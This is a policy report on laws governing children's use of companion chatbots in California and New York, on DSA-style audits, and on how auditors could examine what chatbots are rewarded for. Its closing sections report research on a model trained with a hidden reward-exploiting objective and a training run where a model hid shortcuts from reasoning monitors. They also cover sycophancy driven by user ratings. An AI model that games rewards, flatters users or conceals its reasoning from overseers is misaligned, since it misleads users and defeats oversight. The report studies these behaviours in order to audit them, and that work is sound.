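| Time limits | California: one hour a day by default | California: one hour per session and two hours a day by default |
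| Parental choice | A parent can allow a personalized feed | California: a parent can change the defaults. New York: no exception for parental consent |
| Personal data | No ranking based on a child's data without parental consent | California: memory off by default. New York: no use of personal information from earlier sessions |
| Simulated relationships | No rule | Restricted in both states |

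### How California reached a compromise

In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the stricter AB 1064. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the behaviour the bill targeted abhorrent. But he argued that California could not prepare children for a world full of AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether", and he promised to work on a new bill based on SB 243.

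Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that child safety and civil society groups criticized both the measure and the attempt to bypass the legislature. Common Sense Media and OpenAI dropped the measure, but SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill both build on its framework.

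Late amendments weakened some parts of SB 1119 and strengthened others. The June version would have required operators to delete children's chats within 48 hours by default and to alert linked parents within 12 hours to a substantial risk of serious harm. The final law only requires operators to turn memory off, and it lets them choose how to respond to an imminent threat of self-harm. But it also requires them to turn off all push notifications by default, while the June version restricted notifications only at certain hours.

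The Senate approved the resulting bill 39–0. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that OpenAI also supported it. That suggests a large developer can accept the law, but a smaller one may find it harder. The American Innovators Network had argued that the June version would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

### What Adam's Law requires

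Adam's Law lets operators either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that identifies minors and keeps them out must also publish a description of how it checks ages, but has few other duties.

An operator that allows children to use its product must complete a risk assessment before release and take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it finds. If the operator uses only public benchmarks, it must justify not running other tests. It must also publish a child safety policy describing its age checks, default settings, crisis protocol and other safeguards, although a "high-level description" is enough.

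Only a parent can change the default settings:

- Memory of earlier conversations is off.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use of the operator's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place. Parents must also be able to block access completely for a child under 16. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can reopen stored conversations if the operator does not use them to build a lasting profile. For this age group, the law also seems to allow memory by default if the operator has effective controls against weakening its safety measures.

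The time limits have gaps. The law does not specify how long a break must last before a new session begins, and the daily total covers only one operator's chatbots, so a child who reaches the limit on one app can open another operator's.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human or capable of emotion, or claiming to understand the child through a special relationship. The same requirement applies to excessive flattery, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and asking for money to keep the relationship going.

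Under the final text, an operator can respond to a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by notifying a linked parent or connecting the child directly to a crisis line. This is less strict than Lecher's report that operators will have to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm. Separately, an operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot.

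*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that most of its new duties begin on July 1. The law also repeals SB 243's protections for known minors, including break reminders every three hours, and sets no later date for the repeal. California therefore appears to have left a six-month gap in which the old protections for minors have ended and most of the new ones have not begun. SB 243's suicide-prevention protocol, which covers users of all ages, remains in force throughout.

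### What S9051B prohibits

New York's law contains no time limits, parental controls or risk assessments. S9051B instead lists twelve "unsafe" features, which fall into five groups.

| Concern | Listed features |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels human emotions; deceiving minors about its mechanical nature; personal opinions and emotional appeals |
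| Simulating a relationship | Implying a personal, professional or authority relationship; other companionship or deceptive features that the attorney general adds by regulation |
| Working on a child's emotions | Flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions about feelings; use of older personal information |
| Dangerous or sexual material | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; sexually explicit content |
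| Isolation and weakened safeguards | Encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails |

Some of these features are dangerous in any product, but others are common in useful ones. A homework tool that says "as your tutor, I'd start with question two" arguably implies a professional relationship, though California's law would probably allow the sentence.

The law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, passed the Assembly unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul presented it as building on the state's feed law. The chatbot law is stricter in that New York parents can agree to a personalized feed but not to a companion that claims to be their child's friend.

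### Using what a child confided earlier

New York's rule on older information bars a chatbot from using information about a user's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" if it is more than 12 hours old or comes from any previous session. If a child closes the app and returns an hour later, the chatbot may not use information on these subjects from the earlier session.

This clause restricts only the use of sensitive information about a minor's health. It stops a companion from opening a conversation with "are you still upset about your dad?" but does not stop the company from storing what the child said. LaCasse, however, quotes Hochul as saying that chatbots will no longer be allowed to "keep" such information.

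A broad rule on memory can also remove a safeguard. Suppose a 15-year-old tells an assistant on Monday that she hasn't eaten all day, and on Tuesday asks for a very low-calorie lunch. Monday's message makes Tuesday's request more worrying. New York's clause has no safety exception, so the assistant has less information for recognizing disordered eating, which it still must not promote. California's definition of memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety", so an operator there could take Monday's message into account.

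That exception could also let a company keep detailed records of children's moods in the name of safety and then use them to make its companion more appealing. A better rule would let a safety system read older messages but bar any other use of them.

### Establishing a user's age

For apps, California relies on its Digital Age Assurance Act. Eichen and Leong explain that the act requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup and to pass on one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The chatbot company does not need to see an identity document.

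When no signal establishes the user's age, as often happens in a web browser, operators must use the standard from the state's feed law. The attorney general's draft rules allow facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor. They do not accept a user's own statement of age.

The two routes differ in strictness. An app may treat a child as an adult if a parent set up the tablet, while a website may require an adult to submit a face scan. The first route protects privacy better, but its accuracy depends on what someone entered during setup.

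In New York, according to Brinsa, every user gets the child's version until shown to be an adult. Rules under the state's feed law set the approved methods of checking age. Until such rules take effect, operators must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention. They can accept a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer more than one method, including at least one that either requires no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

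The choice of age-check method affects both how many minors get the adult version of a service and how many adults are wrongly restricted. Suppose a service has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and its age check misclassifies 5% of each group. The service would give the adult version to 5,000 minors and the child version to 45,000 adults. If the company tightens the check until only 1% of minors pass as adults, it might wrongly restrict 20% of adults. Only 1,000 minors would then get the adult version, but 180,000 adults would have to prove their age another way or accept the restrictions.

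### The UK, Australia and the EU

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers chatbots mainly when they are part of services that let users share content or search the web. Since July 2025, covered services that allow pornography or material promoting suicide or self-harm have had to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from it. A companion chatbot that does not search the web, let users share content or produce pornography could fall outside the act, even if a child became attached to it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but this alone would not restrict simulated friendship, which is legal.

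Australia regulates companions more directly, through an industry code that the eSafety Commissioner enforces. Since March 2026, the code has required age assurance before a companion chatbot gives access to sexual material or content promoting self-harm. Fraser and colleagues consider Australia strong on "locks and blocks", meaning age gates and content filters, and on company accountability, but weaker on addressing harmful relationships with chatbots. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, in force since December 2025, does not cover stand-alone chatbots.

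For now, the EU relies on the AI Act and the DSA, neither of which sets default time limits or memory rules for companions. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. The proposed KIDS Act partly resembles both American laws in its rules on simulated relationships and its risk assessments.

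### Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat

Character.AI, whose users create characters for others to talk to, went further than any of these laws. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported on October 29, 2025 that the company would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

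The company also introduced new age checks. If these left doubt that users were adults, they had to verify their age through an outside firm, Persona, to keep using the adult version, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the platform, describes the platform's enforcement as weak and says users could easily sign up with a false age. It gives anecdotal evidence that some young people still got in after the change, but does not measure how many stayed, left or moved to another app.

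Dataconomy's *Character.AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025) reports that under-18 use had already fallen before the announcement, following earlier safety features, but gives no figures. Children may have left, used the service less or started claiming to be adults. Those claiming to be adults would no longer be counted as minors but would keep full access.

Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, described anguish among heavy teenage users as Character.AI wound down their access. Their distress suggests that a company closing such a service should warn its users, reduce access gradually and direct them to other support. The distress does not prove that the chats were good for the teenagers, since they could also be upset at losing something they depended on.

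In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection to seek a buyer. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and does not single out the withdrawal. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites lawsuits over the deaths of minors and trouble earning revenue. The bankruptcy therefore does not show that a companion company needs teenage users to survive.

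### Whether limits and controls change behaviour

The clearest figures on default time limits come from TikTok. In 2023 it set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could continue by entering a passcode. In the company's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok that NPR reported on in October 2024. The same documents describe TikTok's break-reminder videos as not altogether effective.

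People can benefit more from limits they choose themselves. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) studied about 2,000 American adults. Those who could set their own limits spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media and similar apps over 12 weeks. However, these adults had volunteered for a study of phone use, and many teenagers may not want a limit.

California's limit is harder to lift than TikTok's because a child cannot change it alone. It should therefore cut time on a given chatbot by more than the 1.4% that TikTok's limit did, provided that the operator knows the user is a child. Its effect on a child's total use is less certain because other chatbots are easy to reach. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* mentions reports of teenagers using Character.AI for as long as seven hours a day. Under a two-hour limit, such a teenager could spend the other five hours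 away from chatbots or on competing apps.

Few families use optional parental controls. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenagers had accounts linked to its parental tool, or about 2% of its roughly 20 million teenage users in the US. The figure supports California's decision to make the protective settings the default, because a tool that parents must first find and switch on would miss most children.

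Evidence on chatbots' parental controls is much more limited. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result shows that parents cannot take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well.

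OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for ages 13 to 17, in August 2026. It has stronger protections around self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). In October, Common Sense Media called the product an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). That verdict is about how the product performed in tests and does not show whether teenagers who use it are better or worse off than those who use the standard version.

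There is little evidence that break reminders work on chatbots. SB 243 requires one only every three hours, so a child may chat for most of an evening before seeing the first. Adam's Law requires usage reminders but sets no interval. Many reminders also tell users that they are talking to an AI, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that this adds little when people already know. Regulators could ask operators to test reminders on randomly chosen groups and publish how they affect session length and late-night use.

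### Objections and replies

Ambrose's privacy objection to age checks has some merit. Companies can lose or misuse the data they collect, and someone who wants to ask about a medical problem may not want to show identification first. New York's law partly addresses this objection by requiring operators to delete age data immediately after the check, except where they need it for legal compliance, and barring them from using it for other purposes.

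Ambrose proposes a "child flag" that parents could switch on in a device's settings and that apps would have to check. California's age signal works similarly but covers every account, not just those where a parent has opted in. The flag collects less data, but if parents set it as rarely as they link Snapchat accounts, most children would go without one.

Chat histories are also a privacy risk, often a bigger one than age checks. Brinsa reports that a bidder in Character.AI's bankruptcy offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' conversations, and that the deal depended on transferring these without asking users again. A law that makes companies delete a child's face scan but lets them keep years of the child's chats protects the less revealing record. Adam's Law bars operators from selling children's personal information, but most of its data rules do not begin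 until July 2027.

A more serious objection to outright bans is that isolated teenagers could lose support. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, found users who wanted sexual content blocked but objected to losing emotional and creative support. Some used chatbots to cope. The study also offers a reason for firmer rules, since one user reported that a bot continued to use sexual language after they told it they were underage.

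The two American laws avoid a total ban, but they could still make chatbots less supportive. A company worried about California's clause on emotional reliance might have its assistant give a lonely teenager only a hotline number. The law helps by explicitly allowing age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Regulators could also clarify that a chatbot may listen to a child but may not discourage the child from talking to anyone else.

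Time limits create a similar problem. A teenager with a two-hour limit might use it all on homework and then have no access when distressed at night. A parent can raise the limit, but that doesn't help a teenager whose parents are absent or hostile. An exception for crisis support would barely weaken the limit, and a separate allowance for schoolwork would make it easier to defend.

Adults may also get the child version if an age check fails or they refuse to take one. This hardly matters for some of the listed features, since few adults want a chatbot that encourages secrecy or promotes self-harm. It matters more for a widower who values a companion that remembers his wife's name. He can keep that feature by proving his age, provided the company offers a method he trusts. A company that applies California's protections to everyone may lift the time and memory defaults only once it actually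 knows that a user is an adult.

### The model that adults and children share

A company can provide most of these protections without changing how the model is trained. It can add a timer, a memory switch, standing instructions and filters to the same model that adults use. The child's version therefore starts with any tendency to flatter that the model acquired in training.

One provision of Adam's Law comes close to regulating training. It bars operators from using a child's personal information beyond what is necessary for a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining the service the child requested. Ratings and conversations linked to a child's account are probably personal information, so the rule may keep them out of training. A company could reply that training is part of maintaining the service. Even if that argument failed, the children would still use the same model as everyone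 else, as adults who opt out of training do.

A developer could train a separate model for minors with no user ratings in its reward. That would cost more, and children the age check missed would still get the adult model. Changing the objective of a single model for all users would also protect those children, people who have just turned 18, and vulnerable adults. Fraser and colleagues argue that age is too narrow a measure of vulnerability, and their list of deaths includes a Belgian father who had been talking to a chatbot on Chai.

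## Audits of what chatbots are rewarded for

Finding out why a chatbot flatters children takes access to the company's records and models, and legally required audits are one way to give outsiders that access. The EU has the longest experience of such audits, with three rounds under the DSA.

### Three rounds of audits under the DSA

Article 37 requires very large services to hire auditors each year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that these auditors must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. According to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), auditors must recommend specific measures whenever an opinion is not positive, and the reports must be made public.

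Most companies hired large accounting firms. Among eight social media platforms in the first round, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X. On average, auditors judged that companies had met more than 85% of the Digital Services Act's requirements, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

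KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

| Opinions | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| All duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| All duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
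| All duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Recommender duties (Articles 27 and 38): negative | 13% to 25%, depending on the duty | None |

Many of the remaining comments on recommender systems were about weights, because platforms still gave too little detail on how they prioritize different parameters.

Auditors were less positive about Article 35, the duty to reduce risks. Of the 2025 opinions on it, 30% were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative. In the other 17% of cases the auditor reached no conclusion, for several social media platforms because the European Commission had an open investigation.

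### Paid by the platform, judged by its definitions

The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, which worries critics, and X's case shows why. The auditor FTI gave X negative opinions on several duties, including risk assessment and mitigation, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X then hired a different auditor, whose 2025 report contained no negative opinion on any individual duty. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data.

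A company that can replace a critical auditor has some power over the next one, though one case does not prove that auditors soften their findings to keep clients. X may have fixed some problems between the two audits. Paid auditors can also repeat a critical finding. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that in the latest round FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

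Auditors also lack agreed benchmarks. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, quotes EY as saying that it had to supplement many of Facebook's obligations with Facebook's own legal determinations, benchmarks or definitions. Pinterest's auditor judged the platform's settings against a definition of "directly and easily accessible" that Pinterest had supplied. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors assessed eight platforms on the rule for labelling influencers' advertisements. The auditors interpreted the rule differently and tested compliance with varying rigour, but they passed all eight platforms.

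The auditors also disagreed about how open Commission investigations should affect their overall opinion. X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason.

Auditors' access to evidence is another weakness. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audit reports of 19 services and found significant challenges in verifying platforms' claims about themselves. Chapman found little discussion of platforms' own data, such as their weights or user surveys. FTI had planned to test X's recommender system directly but lacked the resources. Pinterest's auditor went further than most, reading model documentation and code to confirm that opting out of profiling changed the main parameters. This is the closest precedent for reading a chatbot's reward specification, although it showed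 only that the opt-out worked and did not establish what the ranking rewarded.

An auditor's positive opinion on a recommender duty can also conflict with a court's view. The audit reports published a few weeks after the Amsterdam court ruled against Facebook and Instagram contained no negative opinion on Article 27 or 38 for any service. The audits covered an earlier period, but the ruling concerned a design Meta was already using.

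ChatGPT will now need an annual audit too. The Commission designated it on the same day as Reddit and Roblox, and the three bring the number of very large services to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Most services designated in 2024 published their first audit reports in late 2025, so ChatGPT's first report may not appear before late 2027. Lawyers still disagree about how far the DSA covers conversations that involve no web search. Auditors have often adopted other companies' definitions of their services. If ChatGPT's auditor does the same, OpenAI could largely determine whether anyone examines how it trains the chat model.

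### The audit duty in Adam's Law

California's audit duty covers companion chatbots directly. Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and the second applies if AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors, takes effect by January 1, 2027. The governor signed AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, and Adam's Law the next day, so the second version should apply.

In the first version, the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The second version has no such requirement, although the official summary printed above the statute still mentions it. Under AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor instead signs a statement that the audit met that law's requirements. An officer of the audited company must attest that the summary it sends to the attorney general is accurate, but expressly not under penalty of perjury.

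| Question | Second version of the audit section |
|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | Operators that let children use a companion chatbot, except, until 2032, those with revenue below $500 million in the previous year |
| When? | By January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's first release if that is later, then every two years |
| What about updates? | Another audit before a substantial modification, if the operator's own risk assessment shows a higher risk to children |
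| What does the auditor assess? | The internal controls, processes and systems needed to comply with Adam's Law |
| What may the auditor see? | "All documentation reasonably necessary", though the operator may require on-site review and restrict copying |
| Who sees the results? | The attorney general gets a summary, and the full report on request "for cause". The public gets a high-level summary |
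| Can researchers see the report? | The law gives them no right to |

The June draft was stricter. It would have required annual audits under rules written by the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The attorney general would have received every report and could have shared it with researchers who signed confidentiality agreements. Other researchers could have applied for anonymized, aggregated audit data. Researchers discovered the inconsistencies in the DSA audits by comparing auditors' methods, which outsiders will find hard to do without these provisions.

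AB 1405 adds some useful safeguards, although the audited company still pays the auditor. Auditors must list the limitations of their work, including any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. They may not audit systems they helped to build, and an individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Licensed accountants can meet these requirements by following their profession's own standards.

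California will start registering auditors on January 1, 2029, which is also the deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots. AB 1405's detailed rules on independence apply to registered auditors, and the second version of the audit section has none of its own. For an audit finished in 2028, the only safeguard of independence in either law therefore appears to be the basic requirement of an "independent third-party auditor".

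Because of the revenue threshold, the first audits will mostly cover large developers of general assistants. Many dedicated companion apps probably earn less than $500 million a year and could avoid an audit until 2032.

### Whether the California audit reaches training

Adam's Law requires the auditor to report whether an operator has "established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law. For flattery, the auditor must describe the operator's measures against excessive praise and document the operator's tests of those measures, but does not have to run any new tests. The law also does not mention training objectives, reward models or release metrics. An operator could therefore pass even if its chatbot were still rewarded for flattery.

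Two provisions could help an auditor examine training. The audit must cover the operator's controls on the use of children's personal information, so an auditor could ask whether children's ratings and conversations enter the training data. An auditor could also request the reward specification as "reasonably necessary" documentation, arguing that nobody can judge a safeguard against flattery without knowing whether training rewards flattery. The operator might reply that none of the law's duties concern the reward. Even if the auditor won that argument, access to documentation does not clearly include permission to run the reward model.

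As written, the audit mainly covers compliance paperwork and the operator's own evidence about outputs. The state agency that registers auditors can adopt further professional standards, including for competence, but it would be hard to justify using that power to require auditors to examine what the chatbot is rewarded for.

### An audit of the objective

An audit of what a chatbot is rewarded for would need six steps, each with a different level of access.

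| Step | What it can show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the reward specification and release metrics | What the company chose to reward | Internal documents, training configuration files and interviews with staff |
| 2. Score matched answers with the reward model | Whether the reward favours flattery | Permission to run the reward model and automated graders on the auditor's own texts |
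| 3. Compare versions before and after user feedback | Whether user feedback made the chatbot flatter people more | Saved versions of the model, or a copy retrained for the audit |
| 4. Inspect A/B test decisions | Whether the company selects versions for engagement | Test results and decision records, including those for rejected versions |
| 5. Test the deployed model | What users actually get | Ordinary accounts that the company cannot recognize as the auditor's |
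| 6. Check for drift after updates | Whether behaviour is gradually changing | Notice of every update and continued access to an old version |

An auditor reading the specification would list every reward signal with its weight, the data behind it and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The auditor would then compare this list with the configuration file used in the training run, because a document written for auditors might be incomplete or out of date. Tracing each signal back to its data would expose any hidden proxy for retention. The metrics used to decide which models to release need the same checks.

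**Scoring matched answers.** An auditor could write 500 pairs of answers to users' messages and have the reward model score them. The answers in each pair would match in length, warmth and detail, but only one would agree with the user. The user would be right in half the pairs, so that a reward model that always favoured disagreement would fail. Sharma and colleagues' test of the reward model behind Claude 2 shows that this is practical.

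Small differences in score can matter. In the earlier worked example, a reward advantage of only 0.034 raised the chatbot's rate of flattering the user from 50% to 66%. The effect of a difference depends on the penalty used in training, so the auditor would have to take that penalty into account. Scoring the pairs with each signal separately would show whether the advantage came from user ratings, paid annotators or an automated grader.

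Comparing an old release with a new one can show that flattery increased, but not why. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, combined the thumbs-up signal with other changes. A better test would train two copies of one saved model identically, except that only one would receive the user signal. This is expensive for a large model. Using a shorter training stage or a smaller model would cost less, but the auditor would be less confident that the result applied to the released chatbot. Companies would also need to keep the saved models, which Adam's Law does not require, although it does require them to keep documentation.

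Suppose a company made 30 decisions in two years about which chatbot version to release, and in 12 of them the version with the best retention was not the one that flattered users least. If the company chose the high-retention version in 11 of those 12 cases, it was selecting for engagement, regardless of its written policy. An auditor would need records of the rejected versions to discover this.

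The auditor should test the app that people use, with its standing instructions and memory, since the same model may behave differently through a developer interface. Some test accounts should simulate teenagers and have weeks of stored conversation. The company should not know which accounts are tests.

Checks for drift should be automatic, with the same tests run after every model update. If a company updates its model as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, about ten updates will pass between two scheduled California audits. An extra audit would be due only if an operator's own assessment found a higher risk to children, and an operator that does not measure flattery is unlikely to find one.

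Companies will object that these audits expose trade secrets, but an auditor can run a reward model on the company's premises without copying its parameters. Adam's Law already permits on-site review for documents. Cost is a stronger objection, mainly to retraining, so a regulator could require the other five steps routinely and order retraining only when their results suggest that user feedback has caused a problem.

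### How many test conversations are enough

Suppose the old version of a chatbot flatters users in 20% of test conversations and the new version in 26%. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, an auditor can divide it by its standard error:

z = (0.26 − 0.20) / √(0.23 × 0.77 × 2/n)

Here n is the number of independent prompts given to each version, and 0.23 is the average of the two rates. An auditor would usually treat a z above 1.96 as evidence of a real difference, because chance alone produces a value at least that far from zero only 5% of the time.

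| Prompts per version | z | How often chance alone would produce a gap this large | Probability of detecting a true rise from 20% to 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1.0 | about 1 time in 3 | about 17% |
| 1,000 | about 3.2 | about 1 time in 700 | about 89% |

A company that tests 100 prompts could honestly report "no significant increase" after an update that made flattery almost a third more common. A regulator should therefore set a minimum sample size or require companies to report the smallest increase their test could reliably detect.

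The prompts must also be independent. An auditor who writes 100 prompts and rewords each one nine times has 1,000 prompts. But if the chatbot responds similarly to all versions of a prompt, those 1,000 may provide less information than 200 independent prompts.

Gradual drift is harder to detect. If flattery starts at 20% and rises by one percentage point with each update, even a test with 1,000 prompts gives a z of only about 0.6 for each step. After six updates the total rise is six points, which the same test would detect easily. Auditors should therefore compare each new version with a fixed old one as well as with its predecessor.

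### Finding an objective nobody disclosed

The first four steps assume that the company knows what it rewarded and hands over accurate records. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether auditors could uncover an objective without being told about it.

Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a supposed tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

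Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data all found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer could, and did not find the objective.

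With only four teams, the experiment cannot show how much each kind of access helps. The training data was also unusually revealing because it contained documents that described the flaws outright. A real company's data might contain only millions of ratings that slightly favour agreement. Still, the result supports giving auditors more access than a chat window provides, particularly when they need to explain a behaviour rather than just record it.

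Researchers have since automated parts of this work. In July 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that an AI agent solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one model holds test conversations with another and a third model grades them. With such tools, the last two steps of an audit take much less work. Højmark and colleagues' 2026 method could help an auditor who can fine-tune copies of the model. It tests whether a model changes its behaviour to suit what it believes about its grader.

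### A shared test of social behaviour

Auditors also need agreed tests for the deployed model. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one candidate, a benchmark that checks whether chatbots encourage intimacy, dependence or longer conversations. The researchers, at the University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley, first wrote a design code with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. Its rules include bans on claiming human experiences, offering unsolicited flattery, presenting the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships and using hooks to prolong a chat.

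To test models against the code, the researchers searched WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for opening messages that had led to violations. They kept 322 of these and had language models write another 647 based on real conversations. The 969 messages provide 3,147 checks, each testing whether a reply to one message breaks one rule. A language model grades the replies, and replacing it with either of two others barely changed the models' ranking.

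Across 26 models, the results varied widely:

- xAI's Grok-3 broke the rule in 67.3% of checks, the highest rate, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest at 13.8%.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in April 2026, had a rate of 27.2%.
- Three Claude Opus models released between February and September 2026 improved only from 30.8% to 28.6%.
- Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%.

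More capable models did not necessarily do better, and giving models extra time to reason did not help. On average, the 26 models violated the flattery rule 54% of the time. They did worse at disclosing that they were AI to users who seemed to treat them as a person, failing 63% of the time. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of the disclosure checks.

The researchers selected messages likely to cause violations and included a check only if at least one of three older models had failed it. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often chatbots misbehave in ordinary use or how many users encounter a problem.

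The code is also stricter than the law in places. It counts unsolicited praise as a violation, whereas California's law restricts only praise that is excessive and disproportionate. A regulator could adopt the method but would have to rewrite some of the rules. EUDAIMONIA examines only replies, so it cannot show whether a violation came from user feedback or some other part of training.

### When good scores mislead

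Companies can train their models to do well on a test once it is public. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026, and four of the models they evaluated came out in September. To check whether these models had only learned the public messages, the researchers kept 229 longer conversations secret. Violation rates were higher in the secret conversations, but Grok-4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still did best, so their improvement was not limited to the published messages.

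However, the secret conversations came from the same collection and had only two to five turns. They show that the improvement extends to similar chats, but not that it would last through months of conversation with an AI companion.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of reducing misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in one test improved the scores on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though this training looked less like the test. An auditor should therefore ask what training produced a good score, and use at least one test quite different from anything in that training.

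Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable alternative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized a model when its reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress to anyone monitoring only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

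The same could happen with flattery. If a developer penalized a chatbot for reasoning such as "the user will like this answer more", the chatbot might learn to omit that reasoning and still give the flattering answer. An auditor who plans to rely on a model's reasoning should first check the reward specification for any signal that scores the reasoning, whether or not the developer intended it to.

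Averages can also hide harm to a small group, such as the 2% of simulated users to whom Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot gave harmful advice. A set of 1,000 prompts written to represent all users might include only 20 from such people, and without stored history the chatbot might not be able to identify any of them. Auditors should therefore test vulnerable groups separately, with enough prompts for each.

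### Keeping a record between audits

Auditors can do little if a company has kept no records. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed that developers keep a "reward report" that records what a system optimizes for, why they chose that objective, what could go wrong and how they will monitor it. Developers update the report whenever the system or its objective changes. The researchers wrote an example for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot designed to improve through conversations with the public.

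A reward report records changes to a system over time, whereas a model card typically describes one finished model. For the GPT-4o update, an entry could have recorded the new thumbs-up signal, its weight, the expected benefit and the risk that users would reward flattery. It might also have reminded OpenAI before the launch that it had no test for that risk. Afterwards, an auditor could have compared the entry with the configuration file and the A/B test results.

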